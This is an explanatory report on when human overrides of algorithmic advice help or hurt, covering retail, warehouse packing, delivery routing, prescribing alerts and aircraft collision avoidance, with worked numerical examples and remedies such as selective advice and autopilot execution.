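Retailers can test the effects of overrides more directly because they can experiment with their own decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power...*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose software helped decide which products to stock. They found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

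But the overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing. Software that learns from past sales has little data on a new product and may not predict a rise in demand. A merchant might know, for example, that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part tends to fail. For an established product, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to introduce a mistake than to add missing information.

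As with the judges, overrides helped where people had relevant information that the advisor lacked. This pattern also suggests a limit to what Zara's experience with clearance prices can show, because the software could use the sales history of products at the end of a season.

Warehouse workers sometimes depart from advice for physical reasons. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied packing at the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers received software instructions on which box to use and how to arrange the items. Workers deviated from the instructions on 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

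Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers departed from the software's recommendations. Some had a better solution because they had information the software lacked, for example that a soft item could be squeezed into a smaller space. Others found the recommended arrangement too difficult and took a larger box. Everything might have fit in the recommended box, but the software did not account for the effort of packing it.

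A randomised experiment showed that the second kind of deviation was partly caused by a fault in the advice. New software adjusted the recommendation in advance for packages that workers were likely to switch to a larger box. The share of those packages that workers switched fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. A plan that wastes a little space can therefore be better than a tighter one that workers struggle to carry out.

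### Delivery drivers and the planned order of stops

Delivery drivers also depart from planned routes that ignore practical parts of their job. Route software typically orders stops to minimise travel time or cost, but drivers may care about where they can park, which side of the road an address is on, or whether a street is safe. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their deliveries, using data from more than 6,000 real routes. The organisers treated the drivers' choices as knowledge for software to learn rather than as errors.

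Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, give an example of how much travel time such choices can add. For one set of deliveries, the fastest route their software found took 172 minutes of travel, while the route in Amazon's data took 177. A compromise that resembled Amazon's route more closely took 174.5. The paper describes the 177-minute route both as one a driver drove and as one Amazon planned, so it is unclear whose preferences it reflects.

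The extra five minutes are about 3% of the travel time, which excludes time spent at the stops. On a route with 150 stops, a driver would make up the difference by saving an average of two seconds at each, perhaps by parking closer to the door or not having to cross a busy road. Extra travel time alone is therefore not enough to show that a deviation made the route worse. Mesa and colleagues did not measure savings at the stops, so the example does not show that the longer route was better overall.

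Fuel and vehicle wear may matter more to the company than to the driver, and a driver may also prefer a familiar order of stops out of habit. To separate useful deviations from habitual ones, a company would need to record total working time, including parking and walking, and compare similar routes where drivers did and did not follow the plan.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were more favourable for creating content such as text.

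When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two tended to give better results than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make its results worse, as expected from the joint-accuracy formula.

The average does not apply to every person or workplace. The better bail judges improved on an algorithm that outperformed most of their colleagues. In Dane County, judges were more accurate than the tool in some respects, but seeing its recommendations did not make them measurably better. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were also much shorter than a judge's career and used AI systems older than those of 2026.

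Newer studies have not overturned the main finding, but they add exceptions. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed in 2026 are broadly consistent with it. In the 2026 experiment on default judgments, however, reviewers with AI generally did better than either the reviewers or the AI alone.

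## Ways to reduce harmful deviations and keep useful ones

Getting people to follow advice more often can also stop them from correcting the advisor's mistakes. Take the earlier example of an advisor that is right 85% of the time, and an operator who overrides half of its wrong advice and 15% of its right advice. The table compares two remedies, per 100 recommendations:

| | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
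|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.8 | 7.5 | 79.8 |
| Halve all overrides | 6.4 | 3.8 | 82.4 |
| Halve only overrides of right advice | 6.4 | 7.5 | 86.1 |

A remedy that reduces harmful and useful overrides equally can never make this operator more accurate than the advisor alone, even if it eliminates all overrides. A remedy that reduces only harmful overrides can, so a lower override rate is not enough to show that a remedy works.

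### Advice that allows for deviation

Designers usually compute advice as if the operator will follow all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead ask what software should recommend to someone who will follow only some of it. In their model, the operator follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise acts out of habit:

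operator's behaviour = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × habit

This changes the best advice when one decision affects the next. Suppose an old drug cures 70 of 100 patients. A new drug cures 80 if the doctor lowers the dose after a week, but only 40 otherwise. The doctor usually prescribes the old drug and leaves doses unchanged. The new drug with the lower dose cures the most patients, so the software recommends prescribing the new drug and then lowering the dose.

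If the doctor follows each recommendation 60% of the time, 40 patients get the old drug and 28 of them recover. The other 60 get the new drug. The doctor lowers the dose for 36 of these, of whom 28.8 recover on average, and forgets to lower it for the other 24, of whom 9.6 recover. In total, 66.4 patients recover, fewer than the 70 who would have recovered if the doctor had received no advice.

| Share of recommendations followed | Patients cured |
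|---|---|
| 0% | 70 |
| 40% | 64.4 |
| 60% | 66.4 |
| 75% | 70 |
| 90% | 75.4 |
| 100% | 80 |

Below 75% adherence, the software should recommend the old drug, even though the new one is the better treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an abstract example in which the plan that is best when fully followed leads to worse results than existing practice unless the operator follows at least 95% of it. They prove that at any adherence level between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which ignoring deviation does unlimited damage.

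Advice computed for the right adherence level can never do worse than existing practice, because the software can always recommend what the operator already does. In a simulation of a machine that gradually wears out, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared this kind of advice with advice that assumed full compliance. When the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, assuming full compliance reduced the return by up to 13% of what was achievable, though the two kinds of advice were identical once adherence reached 88%. When the habit was to repair the machine once it broke, the loss was at most about 4%.

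Designers can ignore deviations when choosing what to recommend if each decision has no effect on the others, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients. Deviations still reduce the benefit of the advice, but they don't change which advice is best.

This method takes the number of deviations as given and limits the damage they do, without distinguishing useful deviations from harmful ones. It assumes that the software's recommendations are the best possible for a given adherence level, so it makes no allowance for operators who deviate because they have private information. It also leads to worse results when operators would have followed every recommendation. In the example, a fully compliant doctor who received the cautious advice would cure 70 patients instead of 80. It might be better to fix the weak step, for example by having the software schedule the lower dose when the doctor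 prescribes the new drug.

### Removing alerts that are rarely worth following

Hospitals can switch off the alerts that doctors are usually right to dismiss. Suppose software issues 800 alerts about duplicate drugs, of which 2% are correct, and 200 about drug interactions, of which 30% are correct. Doctors override 95% of the duplicate-drug alerts and 60% of the interaction alerts. Switching off the duplicate-drug alerts raises the share of correct alerts from 7.6% to 30% and lowers the override rate from 88% to 60%.

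The override rate falls even if no doctor responds differently to any alert, and nearly all of the overrides that disappear were justified. Patients benefit only if doctors pay more attention to the remaining alerts, and that benefit has to outweigh the loss of 16 correct alerts about duplicates. The cry-wolf experiments suggest that people respond more to reliable alarms. But selecting alerts carefully does not guarantee that doctors will follow them, since prescribers in the Harvard-affiliated practices overrode 60% of alerts from a list that experts had repeatedly pruned.

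Hospitals can also keep the alerts but make them less intrusive. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a Seoul hospital where drug warnings appear beneath the prescription as the doctor types, instead of in a pop-up window. Doctors can carry on without responding. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million alerts and overrode 61.9% of them.

This override rate is low for prescribing alerts, but the hospital had no comparison group with pop-ups. More than half of the alerts were about doses, which doctors can comply with by changing a number, so the low rate may partly reflect the mix of alerts. The average doctor's override rate was also 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate,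 so the study cannot show whether the design prevented harmful ones.

In aviation, designers can sometimes prevent the situation that causes a needless alert. An aircraft that is about to level off below another one can trigger a TCAS command, because TCAS does not account for the planned end of the climb. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function called TCAP, which slows the aircraft's approach to its target altitude once TCAS gives its first traffic alert. This makes a command less likely. ICAO recommends that pilots slow the approach by hand, but they have to remember to do it.

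TCAP could make pilots look less compliant. Suppose TCAS issues 65 level-off commands, of which pilots follow 63%, and 35 commands to climb or descend, of which they follow 32%. Overall, they follow 52%. If TCAP prevented 40 of the level-off commands, the overall rate would fall to 45%, even though pilots would respond to each type of command as before and make fewer needless manoeuvres.

### Advising only when advice is likely to help

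A more selective approach is to decide case by case whether a person needs advice. Noti and Chen tested this in their experiment on predicting defendants' behaviour. Participants first estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release, and a second algorithm then decided whether to show them the risk algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained this second algorithm on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, each labelled by whether the risk algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person. The risk algorithm had been closer in only a third of them.

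Participants in this group saw advice in 37% of cases, and the decision to show or withhold it was right 74% of the time. In the group that always saw advice, showing it was right only 42% of the time.

Noti and Chen scored each final prediction by its error, the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the defendant broke the terms, 0 if not). The linear score is 1 − error, and the quadratic score is 1 − error², which penalises large errors disproportionately.

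| When participants saw advice | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the second algorithm predicted it would help | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 |

People did better when they saw advice only in well-chosen cases than when they always saw it. Showing advice in random cases did not have this benefit, so showing it less often is not enough, even though people accepted this random advice far more often than those who always saw advice. The last row is an upper limit, since no real system could know the outcome in advance.

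Selective advice can separate useful deviations from harmful ones to some extent, because it withholds advice that a person would be right to reject. It also seems to preserve judgements that people rarely make when they always receive advice. The risk algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People given selective advice predicted zero in 11% of cases.

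People given selective advice wrongly classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% for people given constant advice. But they wrongly classed 23% of the other defendants as high risk, compared with 38% for people given constant advice. If 300 out of 1,000 defendants would break their terms, selective advice would lead to about 29 more missed risks and 106 fewer false alarms. Constant advice would be better if missing a risk did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as wrongly classing someone as high risk.

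The participants were members of the public, and judges or doctors might respond differently. The method requires people to record their own estimate first, which takes time. Designers also need past cases with known outcomes to train it. Operators might come to treat the system's silence as approval of their estimates.

### Letting the autopilot respond

When the autopilot flies TCAS commands, the pilot complies by doing nothing. In the Airbus version, the first traffic alert arms the function, and the command activates it. The aircraft begins to manoeuvre within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, and its target vertical speed is 200 feet a minute beyond the minimum TCAS requires, except when the command is to level off. Pilots can also switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves, following guidance bars on their display.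 The pilots' federation IFALPA asks for this option in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

Letting the autopilot carry out TCAS commands should prevent many late, weak and excessive responses. A 2011 simulation study by the European air traffic research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, found significant safety benefits if the autopilot responded within four seconds. The benefits appeared whether half or all of the aircraft with TCAS had the automatic response, and at both assumed compliance rates. The study also tested issuing commands three seconds later and having the autopilot respond after two seconds, which made the commands more compatible with air traffic control. This suggests that fast responses also help by letting TCAS wait longer, since some conflicts may resolve themselves before it has to issue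 a command.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases when TCAS issued a command. In the other 9%, crews may have flown the manoeuvre by hand, so these cases were not necessarily deviations. But they could matter disproportionately if crews tend to take over in the most dangerous encounters.

Simulator experiments by Amy Pritchett and colleagues give some reason for concern about automating compliance. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance* reports that executing the avoidance manoeuvre automatically seemed to improve compliance overall, but pilots disengaged the automation in some of the same situations where they had failed to comply by hand. In an earlier experiment, described in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014), pilots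 let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the collision avoidance command was confusing and air traffic control had told them to do something else.

Pritchett and Fleming found that the automatic function increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the average share of time that pilots complied with commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. To see how both can happen, suppose ten pilots flying by hand each comply with such a command for 90% of its duration. With the automatic function, six leave it on and comply fully, while four disconnect it and comply for only 20% of the duration. The number of pilots who comply fully rises from zero to six, but average compliance falls from 90% to 68%.

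Automatic execution reduces unintended deviations but still allows deliberate ones, whether useful or harmful. It helps a pilot who is slow or distracted, but a pilot who is confident and wrong can still switch it off. A crew determined to obey the controller, like the Tupolev crew over Überlingen, might have switched it off. The function also carries out unnecessary commands unless the crew intervenes.

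The automatic Airbus function can cause new problems after the danger has passed. When TCAS indicates that the aircraft is clear of the conflict, the function starts returning it to the previously selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute. Pritchett reports that pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using before the command. They also had trouble remembering the speeds or altitudes air traffic control had assigned, because the function had in effect erased those targets.

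### Training for conflicting instructions

Pilots usually practise TCAS commands as isolated events, without the conflicting information they might receive in a real encounter. Fleming and Pritchett designed a training programme that used a cockpit simulator linked to simulated air traffic control, so that a controller's instructions could contradict TCAS (*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, 2015). The programme combined demonstration-based training, which shows people how to perform a task, with event-based training, which has them practise in situations chosen to require a particular skill (Fleming and Pritchett, *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*, 2013).

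The study involved 34 pilots. Eighteen took the training and then faced 12 traffic events, and the other 16 provided a baseline. Trained pilots began complying sooner, and they complied more when TCAS and air traffic control contradicted each other. But across all the events, the share of time they spent in compliance was not significantly different from that of the untrained pilots.

Trained pilots were also less likely to overreact. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) note in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* that overly aggressive manoeuvres have injured passengers and crew and disrupted other traffic. A programme that only urged pilots to respond quickly and firmly might have made overreaction worse.

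The comparison has weaknesses. The trained and untrained pilots took part in separate experiments, so other differences between the two could have affected the results. The pilots also faced the test events soon after practising, whereas a real command may come years after training. Airbus cites training programmes that recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years, so pilots could forget what they had learned between sessions.

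Training of this kind reduces harmful deviations but does not teach pilots to recognise useful ones. That is reasonable for TCAS, because pilots cannot reliably tell during an encounter which commands are unnecessary. It would be poorly suited to prescribing alerts, many of which doctors are right to override. Training for doctors would need to include both right and wrong advice and reward doctors for telling the two apart.

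Coaching can work in clinics too. After Penda Health in Nairobi began coaching its clinicians, those with the tool left fewer red alerts unresolved and made fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The difference in errors is better evidence of a benefit, because clinicians could also leave fewer alerts unresolved by obeying false ones.

### Learning from drivers' deviations

Another remedy is to change the advice so that people no longer have a good reason to depart from it. The Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a 2021 competition to predict delivery drivers' routes, was an attempt to do this. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* that drivers often left the routes Amazon's software had planned. Teams received 6,112 routes of 50 to 250 stops, with the approximate location of every stop,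 details of the parcels, delivery windows and the order in which the driver had visited the stops. They then predicted the order for another 3,052 routes, and a lower score meant a prediction was closer to what the driver had done.

The competition's winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, noticed patterns in the order in which drivers visited the small zones that make up an Amazon delivery area. They wrote these patterns as rules and added penalties for breaking them to a conventional route planner. The planner searched for a short route that broke few rules, and scored 0.0248.

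Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services had software learn the order of the zones from past routes and used a conventional planner only within each zone. Their method scored 0.0374 (lower is better), while a neural network trained only to find short routes scored 0.11 on the training routes. When given the drivers' actual order of zones, their method scored 0.0116, compared with 0.08 when the same zones were in alphabetical order. Much of what the software had to learn was therefore the order of the zones rather than the order of stops within them.

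Routes modeled on drivers' choices also copy their mistakes. The score measured how closely a route resembled the driver's, so a team that found a faster and safer route would have lost points. Wu and colleagues note that drivers like to repeat familiar routes, which may reflect either local knowledge or habit.

Suppose drivers make 100 changes to their planned routes. Sixty of the changes save a minute each, and the other 40 add two minutes each. Software that learned all 100 changes would eliminate the deviations but make the routes 20 minutes longer in total, while learning only the useful ones would save an hour.

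The organisers partly addressed this by grading the routes. They rated 2,718 as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, and tested teams only on high-quality routes. The winners gave high-quality routes more weight than medium ones, while Wu and colleagues left out the low-quality routes and treated the rest alike. Grading helps this method separate useful deviations from harmful ones to some extent, but each grade covers a whole route, and a good route can still include a pointless detour.

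### Reasons, explanations and confidence

Requiring a reason for each override adds a little work, whether or not the override is justified. In Riyadh, many doctors got past this step by typing meaningless text. Reasons could be more useful if the software acted on them. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, prescribers who overrode an alert by promising to monitor the patient often did not follow through. If choosing that reason also ordered the monitoring test, a doubtful override would become safer and still be allowed.

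Explanations are meant to help people judge whether advice is right, but the results have been mixed, according to a review of earlier work in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024). Explanations often make people trust advice blindly, and even experts are susceptible. In the used-car experiment, showing people more of the advisor's reasoning similarly made them override both right and wrong advice less often, which could have done harm if the advisor had been less accurate.

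Zhang and colleagues consider showing the system's confidence more promising. Suppose an advisor makes 80 recommendations with 95% confidence and 20 with 55% confidence, and both figures are accurate. An operator who is right 70% of the time on their own should follow the first group and use their own judgement on the second. This gives 90 correct decisions in 100, compared with 87 for following every recommendation. Showing confidence can help people keep useful deviations and avoid harmful ones, but only if the confidence figures are accurate, and AI systems sometimes give high confidence to wrong answers.

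Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, by requiring a first decision or a short wait. Zhang and colleagues report that this gets people to engage with the advice, but that people dislike it. It also leaves them without help while they form their own view. Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast slightly, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, makes them more willing to use it but does not show them which adjustments are worth making.

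### Helping pilots before they need a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues tested a different approach with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. One group used a map and a table of nearby airports without any AI. A second group also received up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. For a third group, the software made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The fourth group received both the highlights and the recommendations.

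In one of the three scenarios, the destination airport closed and the software's first choice was Hanover. But Hanover was running out of room for diverted aircraft, and the software did not take traffic into account. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose it without thinking about traffic:

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
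| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Pilots who received only recommendations were significantly more likely to overlook traffic than pilots without AI. The other two groups fell in between, but with eight pilots in each group, the study was too small to show reliably that highlights helped. The two pilots in the recommendations-only group who did consider traffic had both first set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

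The highlights also influenced pilots too much. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the marking hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots without AI mentioned the runway only briefly or not at all.

In the other two scenarios, an engine failure and a passenger's medical emergency, every pilot who received recommendations chose the airport the software favoured, including those who also had the highlights. Thinking ahead therefore did not make them reject good advice, although most pilots without AI chose the same airports. After the engine failure, pilots with only the highlights decided about 99 seconds faster on average than those without AI.

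These results suggest that helping people form their own view early may preserve useful deviations without encouraging harmful ones. This works best when people's preparation fits the situation they face. Many pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when the destination closed and they had time to choose.
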